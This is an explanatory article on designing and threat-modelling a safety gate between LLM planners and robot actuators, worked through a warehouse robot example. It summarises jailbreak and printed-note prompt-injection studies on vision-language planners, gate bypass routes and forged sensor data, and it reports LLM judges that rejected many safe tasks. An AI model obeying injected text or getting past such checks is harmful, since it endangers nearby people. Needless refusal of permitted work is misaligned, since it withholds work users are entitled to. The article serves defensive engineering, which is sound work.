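# Threat modelling for a robot safety firewall: adversaries, faults, bypass routes and incident response

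## What is a robot safety firewall, and what goes into a threat model of one?

A robot safety firewall is a validation layer between the software that decides what a robot should do and the motors that do it. It checks every command against a declared set of limits and the robot's current state, then allows, alters or refuses it. Designers also call it a guardrail, a shield, a safety filter or a gate. Its threat model is a written account of what the gate protects, which adversaries and faults it protects against, what measures it uses and what assumptions it relies on.

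Gates have drawn attention because robots now take orders in ordinary language. Older industrial robots took structured goals through fixed interfaces. A robot with a language model in its control loop may also read typed requests, signs in the room, retrieved documents and messages from other machines. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that anyone who can influence this material may steer the robot without touching a motor controller. Their survey collects 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and the defences cluster late in the chain, where plans have already become actions and where the gate works.

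### From instruction to motion

As an example, a mobile manipulator (a wheeled base with an arm) fetches bins from warehouse aisles that people also use. A worker types a request for the blue bin from aisle 4. A warehouse server combines the request with a description of what the robot's camera sees and sends both to the planner, a language model in the cloud. The planner returns a list of steps, which the server passes to the robot over a wireless link. A computer on the robot turns each step into numerical commands, such as a forward speed of 1.5 metres per second. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can steer it over the same link.

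The gate comes after all of this. It holds the robot's operating envelope, the declared limits on speed, force, position and distance to people. Suppose the envelope permits 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle and 0.3 m/s when somebody is within three metres (invented figures). In an empty aisle, the command passes unchanged. If a packer is crouching at a shelf two metres ahead, the gate cuts the speed to 0.3 m/s or refuses the command. Whatever passes goes to the motor controller, which regulates the current in each motor until the wheel turns at the commanded speed. The motor is an actuator, which *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala et al., 2019) defines as any device producing physical motion.

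A fail-closed gate refuses a command when it cannot complete a check, for example because a distance sensor has stopped sending data. Refusing the command may not be enough, so the designer also has to define a safe state for each robot. A robot holding a heavy bin over someone's head should not simply lose power. Its safe state might be a stationary base with the arm braked and the gripper shut.

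A network firewall filters traffic by its source, destination and protocol. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (2024) applies this idea closer to the robot, with a rule language for detecting and preventing intrusions in ROS 2, a common framework that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. But a correctly encrypted command from the right sender can still send the robot at full speed towards the packer, and checking the command's origin would not reveal the danger.

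A model's own refusals act on language, inside the component that an attacker tries to mislead. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that a model's refusals in words do not match the safety of its actions. In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a post on a robotics developers' forum, Julio describes a gate that doesn't read the instruction and checks only the proposed action against the device's declared envelope. One respondent in the thread reported that rewording an instruction pushed a robot policy out of its safe envelope in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the wording never looked unsafe. The figure has no published method behind it, so it deserves little weight as a rate, but it illustrates why a text filter can miss unsafe actions.

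The same respondent asked gate builders to publish how often their gates interrupt harmless work, and reported that his own safety test fired on about 4% of benign episodes. A false stop occurs when the gate refuses a harmless command, and an escape occurs when it lets a harmful one through.

An emergency stop halts the machine when a person presses a button or a safety-rated sensor trips, without evaluating the planner's commands. Julio's design keeps the device's certified stop underneath the gate and independent of the model. This seems right because the gate can block a bad motion before anyone reaches for the button, and the button still works if the gate lets one through.

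### The reference monitor

The gate comes from two separate lines of thought, one in computer security and one in control engineering. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered the threat from a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs, and whom guarding the building would not stop. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

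Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the check doesn't need to defeat it. It must run on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. Anderson's bad example was a Honeywell operating system of the day, which suspended its memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf. With its supporting software, it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine in full.

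For a robot, the second requirement means that every command passes through the gate and no other path leads to the actuators. Security engineers call this complete mediation. A bypass route is any way a harmful motion can occur despite an installed gate, and the simplest kind is an unguarded path. In *Proposal*, a forum thread on testing safety checks at the actuator, one commenter writes that most of the real failures they see come through a path the gate doesn't cover rather than through a weakness in the gate.

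Simple rules suit a small firewall. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) uses fixed rules rather than a learned judge because rules are deterministic, fast and explainable, and applies them mainly to the move command, which carries the greatest risk of collision.

Anderson added that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Robot designers could easily miss this. Each exemption enlarges what is now called the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

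### Runtime assurance

Control engineers developed a similar safeguard for a different reason. They wanted to use controllers that performed well but were too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in this case was the pilot, but the same scheme works when it is a neural network.

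In Hobbs and colleagues' notation, the primary controller produces a desired input *u*_des. The assurance mechanism takes *u*_des and the system's state *x* (position, speed and so on) and outputs the actual input *u*_act, which must keep the system safe and, so far as safety allows, stay close to *u*_des. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies all the safety constraints, which have the form φ(*x*) ≥ 0. Some of these states lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a smaller safe set. Under a given controller, a system that starts in this set stays in it for all later time.

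The warehouse robot shows the difference. Let *d* be the distance to a packer who stands still, and let the constraint be *d* − 0.5 ≥ 0, half a metre of clearance. A robot at speed *v* that brakes at rate *b* needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, so the safe set requires *d* − 0.5 ≥ *v*²/2*b*. With *v* = 1.5 m/s and *b* = 1 m/s² the braking distance is 1.125 m, and the robot has to start braking at least 1.625 m away. At 1.2 m it still satisfies the constraint and can no longer avoid breaking it. A gate that looks only at present clearance would act too late. (The sum leaves out reaction time and a packer who steps forward, both of which make matters worse.)

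The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation and does not have to provide any guarantees. A high-assurance controller is simpler and can keep the system safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches from the first controller to the second when it detects danger. Other designs keep the primary controller in control and make the smallest correction needed to keep its command safe, as when the gate reduces a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s.

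### Why a robot needs both

In theory, runtime assurance already handles a hostile planner. Hobbs and colleagues state the guarantee for any primary controller, so a planner under an attacker's control can do no more harm than a buggy one, provided that it can only propose commands. That condition is the weak point, because the mechanism needs a true reading of *x*, it has to run in every control cycle, and its output has to be the only thing that drives the motors.

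Even accidents can break these conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module leaves the machine unprotected. Deliberate attacks are a greater threat. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) notes that fault-tolerant designs assume no single failure affects all components, but an attacker may cause one that does.

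Unlike a fault such as a worn bearing, an attacker can forge the readings that would reveal the problem. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how Stuxnet, a worm that infected Siemens industrial controllers, drove a motor with a normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz at 1,410 hertz and then at 2 hertz, while operators received information that everything was running correctly.

Mohan and colleagues adapted Simplex to defend against malware. They put the safety controller and decision module on separate trusted hardware, so that an attacker with full administrative rights on the main processor still could not push the physical system into an unsafe state. Their prototype controlled an inverted pendulum, a standard laboratory balancing task. The design assumes that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted hardware and that nobody updates the system remotely. The designers of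 a warehouse robot that takes software updates over its wireless link would need another reason to trust that hardware.

The reference monitor has the opposite gap, because its table can record that the planner may use the drive motors but not whether using them is safe at that moment. The same permitted command is harmless in an empty aisle and dangerous a second later when someone steps out. Anderson also assumed properly working or fault-tolerant hardware, and left user authentication, physical security and protected communications to other measures. A robot gate cannot assume that everything works, because it faces both adversaries, who cause harm on purpose, and faults, which nobody intended. Either can produce the same hazard, which is a situation in which the robot could injure someone or damage something.

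Recent designs combine the two. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) uses an authorization gate, which checks that an action belongs to a mission signed by an authorised person, and a separate safety gate, which checks that the action is physically safe. An action goes forward only if both gates accept it. The trusted computing base has nine entries, including the key store, the clock, both gates and the state estimator (the software that works out where the robot is and what surrounds it). The state estimator is probably the hardest to keep small in Anderson's sense, but it has to be included. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) argues that safety rules need a trustworthy picture of the world.

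### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. In a draft for ROS 2 robots, Moulard and colleagues sort assets into privacy, integrity and availability. They place physical safety, the requirement that the robot not harm its users or environment, under integrity. In the warehouse, the people in the aisles come first, then the goods and the robot. The list should also include the gate's own limits, keys and logs, because protecting the other assets depends on them.

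Actors are the people and systems that interact with the robot. The ROS 2 draft classifies each actor by whether it is human, whether it has expert access, and whether it is close enough for the robot to hurt it. The remote operator and the packer are both human, but only the packer is within the robot's reach. Any actor might be an adversary or give one a password.

Entry points are the places where outside input can reach the system. The obvious ones are networks, administration tools and physical ports. The draft also includes sensors, because a false reading is also an input.

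A trust boundary is a line where data must be checked before anything relies on it. The boundary may have to run between two programs on the same robot, as an example from Moulard and colleagues shows. A robot follows an object at a speed proportional to the distance between them, which a third-party program supplies. If that program is malicious and reports the object as very far away, the robot suddenly accelerates and may hit its user, even though the program never sent a motor command.

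A threat model's assumptions are the claims that must be true for the rest of it to hold. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) assume that no adversary starts with privileged access to the system's computers, and they treat the language model as an untrusted advisor whose output is never safe by default. They also list the threats they exclude: poisoned training data, physical destruction of the robot, attackers with the resources of a state, and coordination among several robots. From a written list of exclusions, the warehouse's owner can at least see which protections to look for elsewhere.

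A threat model lists the threats, each with its countermeasures, between its assumptions and its exclusions. Countermeasures change the system, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis after adding them. For example, Karachristou and Clark observe in *Impact of security on safety*, guidance on robots that work beside people, that a camera which recognises authorised users is itself a new entry point. The threat model is also the starting point for runbooks, which are sequences of steps prepared in advance for named kinds of incident.

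### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

To find threats methodically, analysts first draw a data-flow diagram. Its four kinds of element are external entities such as the operator, processes that transform data, stores that keep it, and data flows, drawn as arrows. Analysts then add trust boundaries as dashed lines and ask what could go wrong wherever an arrow crosses one.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999, lists six kinds of threat to consider, one for each letter. Each kind violates a different security property. The warehouse examples below adapt threats to other robots described by Moulard and colleagues and by Nagaraja and colleagues.

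| Threat | Property lost | Example in the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authentication | A rogue access point poses as the warehouse server, and the robot accepts its commands |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the stored file of joint limits, and the arm moves beyond its safe range |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | After a collision no signed log shows whether the operator, the planner or an intruder sent the command |
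| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper on the camera feed learns the floor plan and where people work |
| Denial of service | Availability | Jamming cuts the wireless link, and a robot without a safe state continues its last action |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The planner calls a skill outside its mission, and no component checks whether it may |

All six STRIDE categories apply to a process, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow. Nagaraja and colleagues analysed six boundary crossings in a ground robot with a cloud-hosted language model. They found that nothing between the user interface and the robot independently checked whether the model's plan was safe. The software that dispatched commands did not check that speeds and waypoints were within safe limits.

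A gate's threat model needs a separate search for faults because STRIDE's six categories don't cover all of them. The ROS 2 draft scores each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. One entry, a user who accidentally misconfigures the robot, gets the maximum total of 15 but fits none of the STRIDE categories, so an analyst who relied only on those categories could miss it.

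### The trust boundaries of the warehouse robot

Three boundaries divide the warehouse system. The first encloses the warehouse server, with its task records and the software that writes prompts. The second encloses the robot's ordinary computer, its camera and its radio. The third, inside the robot, encloses the motor controllers, a laser scanner that measures distances, the sensors that report wheel and joint movement, and a processor that runs only the gate.

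Requests from workers cross the first line, and so do the planner's replies, because the cloud model is outside all three lines. Steps from the server and steering commands from the remote operator cross the second line over the wireless link. The scene in front of the camera also crosses the second line, so words printed on a carton can end up in the description that the planner reads and may be treated as an instruction. Commands from the robot's computer cross the third line into the gate, as do maintenance engineers' changes to the limits or the keys.

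The operator's steering commands go through the gate, as the planner's do. If a designer gave the operator a direct line to the motors for emergencies, the console, the login and the wireless link would all become part of the trusted computing base, by Anderson's corollary.

The packers in the aisle are outside every line and send no commands. The gate's only information about them is the distances measured by the laser scanner. If a distance is wrong, the gate can allow a dangerous speed even though all its rules are correct.

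## How does the gate decide whether a command may move the robot?

The gate runs each command through a series of checks, and the motors turn only if the command passes all of them. In the warehouse, the mobile manipulator has just entered aisle 4, and its ordinary computer sends the gate a command to drive forward at 1.0 m/s. The nearest packer stands four metres ahead.

Designs differ in the order of their checks. It makes sense to start with checks that need no information about the robot's surroundings, because they take little compute and keep malformed or forged data from reaching the more complicated code that follows.

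### Format, signature and freshness

The gate first checks the command against a fixed format, which states the fields it must have and the values each may hold. This guards against malformed input, whether from a buggy program or an attacker. One example is Invariant, an open-source project that its developers describe as a cryptographic firewall for AI-controlled physical systems. It is at an early stage (its core library is at version 0.0.2). An Invariant command carries a timestamp, a sequence number, the position, velocity and effort of each joint, an estimate of the load, a record of the sender's authority and signed sensor readings.

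Numbers can be malformed too. Computer arithmetic has a special value meaning "not a number", and the test "is this speed above 1.5?" is false for it, so a speed check that relies on that test alone would let it through. A format check should refuse any value that isn't finite, as Invariant does for the duration of a permission.

Next, the gate verifies the sender's signature. The robot's computer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the command's contents. The gate holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. Forged commands (spoofing) and genuine commands changed on the way (tampering) both fail this check. An intruder who controls the robot's computer can sign any command, so the remaining checks apply to correctly signed commands too.

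An attacker who can't forge a signature may still record a signed command and send it again. "Forward at 1.0 m/s" might be harmless now and dangerous in an hour. The gate therefore checks a timestamp and a one-time number, both inside the signed part of the message. If the time window is 200 milliseconds (an invented figure), the gate rejects any command older than that, and any command whose number it has already seen within the window. Without the one-time number, an attacker could still repeat a command during those 200 milliseconds. The time window saves the gate from having to remember every number it has ever received, and it also lets the gate reject commands that a congested network delivers late.

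RCAN, a protocol for controlling robots, specifies its own order of checks. It validates the token that identifies the sender, checks the sender's role, drops excess requests to counter flooding, and then scans natural-language instructions for injected commands before they reach a language model. Messages with safety priority must skip the queue, so a request to stop doesn't wait behind a flood of others. A gate could safely adopt this exception if such messages could only bring the robot to its safe state. Otherwise, an attacker would try to label a driving command as a safety message.

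### Authority

A valid signature shows who sent the command, but the sender may have no right to send it. The authority check guards against this threat, which is listed in STRIDE as elevation of privilege. The check becomes more complicated when one party passes permissions to another. In the warehouse, a shift supervisor authorises the server to run deliveries, and the server authorises the robot's computer to carry out one of them.

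Each step in such a chain may keep or narrow the permissions it received but may never widen them. If opsₖ is the set of operations permitted at step *k*, then opsₖ₊₁ ⊆ opsₖ. Nitro Agility's *pic-cat 0.1.2*, an experimental software library that implements a model by Nicola Gallo, enforces this condition whenever one step passes authority to the next. The last step therefore can't have any permission that the supervisor didn't grant at the start, however long the chain is.

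Suppose the supervisor grants permission to drive in aisles 1 to 6 and lift bins, and the server passes on only permission to drive in aisle 4 and lift one bin. If text on a carton then misleads the planner into sending the robot to the loading dock, the gate refuses the command because the server didn't pass on permission to drive there. The protection depends on how narrow the grants are. If the supervisor permits every operation and the server passes on all those permissions, both comply with the rule, but the rule blocks nothing.

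Invariant turns an operator's grant into a signed record with the operator's name, the permitted operations, an identifier for the key and an expiry time. The operator can choose a template such as "pick and place", which permits every joint of one arm for 30 seconds. An expert can also list operations directly, but a grant made this way never expires unless it states a duration. A stricter design would refuse a grant without a duration or give it a short default, since an intruder could use a forgotten permission.

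Another template, for visual inspection, shows why authority can't replace the physical checks. According to its description, it authorises no contact, but it grants movements of the shoulder and elbow, and an arm can hit somebody using only those two joints. AuthGuard-R's separate safety gate covers this gap.

### Operating envelope and distance to people

The gate now compares the numbers in the command with the operating envelope. This check applies equally to a planner's mistakes and an attacker's requests, because 4 m/s is too fast whoever requests it. When nobody is within three metres, the warehouse robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s, so a command for 1.0 m/s passes.

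An arm's envelope needs more entries. Invariant's robot profile has a minimum and maximum position for each joint, with limits on its velocity, torque and acceleration. It also describes where the robot may work, zones it must keep out of and zones near people. The profile has fields for a signature and a sequence number, presumably to stop anyone from substituting looser limits or restoring an old version. Some limits require the gate to store the previous command. Driving forward or backward at 1.0 m/s may be acceptable, but switching from one to the other in a hundredth of a second could throw the bin off.

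The distance check answers the hazard of a collision with a person. The earlier sum for the braking distance left out the reaction time *t*, in which a robot at speed *v* covers a further *v*·*t* metres. With it, the stopping distance is:

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *a* is the deceleration, written *b* in the earlier sum. At 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking, so it stops in 0.35 m. At 2.0 m/s it would need 1.2 m, more than three times as far, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The reaction time has to include the laser scanner's measurement, the gate's calculations and the motor controller's response, so the robot needs more distance to stop if the gate is slow.

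The packer may also be walking towards the robot. The robot takes 0.6 s to stop (0.1 s plus 0.5 s of braking), and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time. Adding the half metre of clearance from the earlier example, the robot needs 0.35 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.75 m. The packer is four metres away, so the command passes.

A robot can't keep its distance when it hands something to a person, so designers limit its force instead. Electronics360, an engineering publication, describes how the robot monitors the torque in its joints and stops or pushes less hard when the force approaches a limit. It cites ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, for limits based on pain. Such limits rest on simplified models of a collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these constraints, examines how they were derived and calculates how much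 typical approximations reduce performance. A designer needs to check that the assumptions behind a limit fit the robot before copying it from the specification into the envelope.

### Task rules, verdict and log

A command can satisfy every numerical limit and still be wrong for the job. The robot might drive past the packer with a heavy bin held high, or park in front of a fire exit. Task rules address such planning errors, as well as malicious requests that stay within the limits. For example, the warehouse could forbid driving while the arm is above a certain height. In this case the arm is folded, so the command passes.

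The gate doesn't let a command through as proposed if any check fails or is unfinished, however good the results of the other checks are.

The gate approves the command by signing it with its own key and sending it to the motor controller, which rejects anything without that signature. This blocks the simplest bypass route, a message sent straight to the motors. The approval should cover the exact speed and expire quickly. If it lasts 0.1 s, a robot travelling at 1 m/s moves ten centimetres before it needs a new one. If no new approval arrives, a watchdog, which is a timer that detects when messages stop, can bring the robot to its safe state.

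Finally, the gate counters repudiation by logging the command, its sender, the sensor readings, the verdict and the reason. It should log refused commands too. Invariant has tools that verify the integrity of its log and look for gaps in the sequence of entries. Its module list also includes a Merkle root, a short value calculated from all the entries. Editing any entry changes this value, so a copy of the value on another machine would expose the edit.

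Invariant also searches recent commands for signs of an attack. Its five detectors look for commands close to the limits, repeated failures of the authority check, similarity to refused commands, gradual drift and statistical oddity. The detectors receive the verdict as an input, so they can raise an alert but can't change the verdict. The default settings make an alert hard to trigger. Each detector produces a score between 0 and 1, weighted 0.25 for authority failures, 0.15 for oddity and 0.2 for each of the others, and an alert requires a weighted total above 0.7. Any three detectors at their maximum add up to at most 0.65, so a persistent attempt to find a permitted operation could fill the log with refusals without raising an alert. A separate threshold for each detector would fix this.

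### Refusing a command or altering it

Now suppose the packer steps forward and is only two metres away when the next command for 1.0 m/s arrives. The gate can refuse the command or replace it with the nearest safe one.

Refusing a command is simple to implement and to explain afterwards. But the robot may stop and start whenever somebody walks past, and people who find the gate annoying may look for ways to switch it off. Refusal also relies on the robot's safe state.

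The warehouse envelope already permits a crude alteration, a cut to 0.3 m/s when somebody is within three metres. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. The designer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. A command is acceptable if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. When the planner's command *u*_des breaks this condition, the gate looks for the command *u* that satisfies it and makes ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² as small as possible.

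For the warehouse robot, let *h* = *D* − 0.5, where *D* is the distance to the packer in metres. If the packer stands still, *h* falls at the robot's speed, *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*D* − 0.5). With α = 0.5 per second, the limit at four metres is 1.75 m/s, so the original command of 1.0 m/s passes unchanged. At two metres, the gate reduces the command to 0.75 m/s. The limit is 0.25 m/s at one metre and zero at half a metre.

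This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real design would include the braking distance in *h*. It would also have to handle a packer walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s from two metres away. The condition then requires the robot to back away at 0.75 m/s, and if a shelf blocks its retreat, no acceptable command exists. The gate then has to fall back on refusal and the safe state. A gate that alters commands therefore still needs everything a gate that only refuses them needs.

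Altering a command also works better for some quantities than others. Driving more slowly down the aisle is nearly always safer, but if the gate halves the force of a grip, the arm may drop the bin on somebody's foot. The gate should report any change to the planner, or the planner will continue as if the robot had carried out the original command. For this robot, the best policy is probably to reduce speeds that exceed the limit and refuse any command that breaks another limit.

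### RoboGuard: a model writes the rules

All of this works when a designer can write the limits down in advance. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) that this becomes harder as robots work in more varied places. For example, a delivery robot should keep out of a construction site, but a rescue robot may have to enter one. Their RoboGuard system, from March 2025, uses a language model to adapt general rules to the robot's surroundings.

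The designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in plain words, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot works, a second language model, separate from the planner, receives these rules and a map of nearby objects and regions. It reasons through each rule and writes formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually be true. If the map shows a person, one formula might be that the robot must never go to that person. The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so a deceptive request can't directly influence the formulas. An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the formulas.

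The algorithm in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper returns the proposed plan if it satisfies the safety formulas, and otherwise returns those formulas alone. They describe the result as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but in practice this is closer to refusing a plan than to finding the nearest safe one.

The tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, with ten versions of each request and three kinds of simulated environment. The strongest attack that didn't adapt to RoboGuard used another language model to rewrite requests until the planner complied. It succeeded 92.3% of the time against the unprotected planner and 2.3% of the time with RoboGuard in place. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate rose to 5.2%. The planner still completed all the harmless tasks,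 which were of ten kinds. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

The formal check guarantees only that a plan obeys the formulas, and the formulas may be wrong. When the researchers stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, successful attacks in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one of their own examples, the robot must leave a doorway immediately according to the model's explanation, but the formula requires it only to leave eventually, so the robot could block the door for an hour without violating the formula.

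RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial with the real robot, it initially generated no relevant formula for a request to collide with a person, because the map contained no people. It generated the formula once the robot had detected someone, in time to prevent the collision. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula to enforce.

### SafeGate: fixed rules for the model's findings

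Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, a system from April 2026 that begins before any plan exists. It has six stages:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the request. It considers the request alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving, and looks each time for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. The last kind covers jobs that go smoothly but leave a danger behind, such as an object in a walkway. The model also lists important facts that it doesn't have.
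2. The system matches each hazard to a template in a library that people wrote, drawing on a safety standard for personal care robots. A template states the conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. Fixed rules decide the outcome. They reject a request with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and defer when a critical fact is missing or a hazard has no template. They authorise everything else.
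4. The system combines the templates into a contract. It contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that trigger a halt.
5. A planner writes a plan, and a program works through it step by step to see whether it would break the contract.
6. A monitor checks the contract before and after each action. After a violation it halts the robot and rejects all further actions.

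The third stage always gives the same answer for the same findings, but those findings come from a language model. If the model misses a hazard entirely, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the command by default. SafeGate therefore fails closed only for hazards that the model detects but can't resolve. The monitor in the sixth stage also leaves gaps, because a single action such as "drive to aisle 4" may last half a minute. If somebody stepped out during that time, only the distance check would detect them.

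Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each task from a single prompt, with RoboGuard, and with SELP, a planner that derives constraints from the wording of a request. Some tasks were ambiguous, and the correct response was to ask for more information.

| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
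| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot defer |

SafeGate has the best combination of results in the first two columns. Its result in the third is weaker, because it asked for clarification on barely a quarter of the ambiguous tasks and accepted or rejected the rest. Any ambiguous task it wrongly accepted wouldn't count in the "unsafe" column. The result for unsafe tasks is based on 100 cases, so the true acceptance rate could still be a few per cent.

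The two tests measured different things, which is why RoboGuard's 39% in the newer one seems to conflict with the results its developers, Ravichandran and colleagues, reported. They attacked a planner with requests for a few kinds of harm that RoboGuard's rules anticipated. Those rules don't cover many of the hazards in the newer test, which arise from missing information or from the state in which the robot leaves a room.

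Obi and colleagues also ran 30 scenarios in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. They tested the contracts and the monitor on a physical robot but reported only that both worked well, without giving success rates. The evidence for SafeGate is therefore much stronger for screening requests than for supervising motion.

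### Fixed rules or a second model as judge?

Fixed rules are far faster to check than a large language model is to call. A gate that handles 100 commands a second has ten milliseconds for each, which is enough for a modest processor to compare numbers with limits but not for a typical model call. Ravichandran and colleagues consider RoboGuard light enough for a robot's control loop because it makes one model call of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). But RoboGuard checks plans such as "go to this region", which arrive much less often than motor commands.

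Fixed rules are also more predictable. The same input always produces the same verdict, so a tester can try speeds just above and below a limit and know what will happen next time. A model's answers can depend on its settings. When RoboGuard's second model reasoned step by step, making its output more random didn't change the results. Without that reasoning, the same change raised the rate of successful attacks from 12.8% to 25.7%.

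The advantage of a model is that it can take context into account. Obi and colleagues describe a request to bring a bottle from the fridge to somebody in a bedroom. The request breaks no rule about speed or distance, but the bottle might contain something harmful, and a model can flag that its contents are unspecified. The same sensitivity makes the judges in their test impractical, because GPT-4o held up nearly half of the safe tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash most of them. Newer models may do better.

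In the warehouse, a second model would be most useful before a request becomes a motor command. It could return a question or add a refusal, but it should not be able to overturn a refusal. The gate would still run its speed and distance checks on every command, including those the model classified as harmless.

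## Which adversaries does the threat model assume?

The threat model for the gate in the warehouse assumes six kinds of adversary: a user who gives harmful instructions, a stranger who puts text or sound where the robot's sensors will detect it, an attacker on the network, a supplier of a tampered model or component, an insider with valid credentials, and a planner that an attacker fully controls. Analysts describe each adversary by its access, abilities and aim, because these determine which checks matter. For example, a signature check stops a forger who lacks the key but not an engineer who has it.

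The list of actors in the ROS 2 threat model is a good starting point. Moulard and colleagues name six: the robot's user, a developer with administrative access, another robot that can physically interact with this one, a remote operator, a cloud service developer, and the cloud service itself. The list omits a visitor who tapes a notice to a shelf and the company that tuned the planner. The draft covers them elsewhere, under sensors and third-party components, so an analyst who worked only from the table of actors would probably miss both.

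### Users and strangers

A user has a login and can type requests. Some want to hurt somebody or break something, and others are curious about what the robot will do. Nagaraja and colleagues put malicious and unwitting users in one class, which makes sense because a worker who pastes in someone else's text can send the same harmful request as a saboteur.

The user's main technique is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get a language model to do what it would normally refuse. Earlier research on jailbreaks dealt mostly with chatbots, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. The RoboGuard tests showed that robot planners are vulnerable too. A jailbreak does not help the user get past the gate's numerical limits, but if a harmful request stays within those limits, only the task rules can stop it.

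A stranger has no login or network access and can only put something where the robot's sensors will register it. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid robot security, points out that these robots work outside secured premises, where people can walk up to them. Warehouse robots work behind walls, but cartons arrive from outside every day with whatever the sender printed on them. The stranger may want to divert goods, keep the robot idle with false warnings, or make it hit someone.

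UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes this weakness in autonomous systems generally. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, Singapore University of Technology and Design, August 2026) measured it for a sorting task. The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They placed a printed note below the baskets and asked three vision-language models, which take both images and text, to plan the next move. They used 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, in three layouts and with three wordings of the command. Ten repetitions of each combination per model gave 5,670 trials.

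The misleading notes produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never did, nor did notes that resembled ordinary basket labels. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a safety rule or the control system worked in 56.7% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule failed unless the command had stated a rule. When it had, they worked 38% of the time on Gemini, apparently because the detailed command gave the note something to overwrite.

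In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. The models had read the note and prioritized it over the operator's command, so better vision would not have helped.

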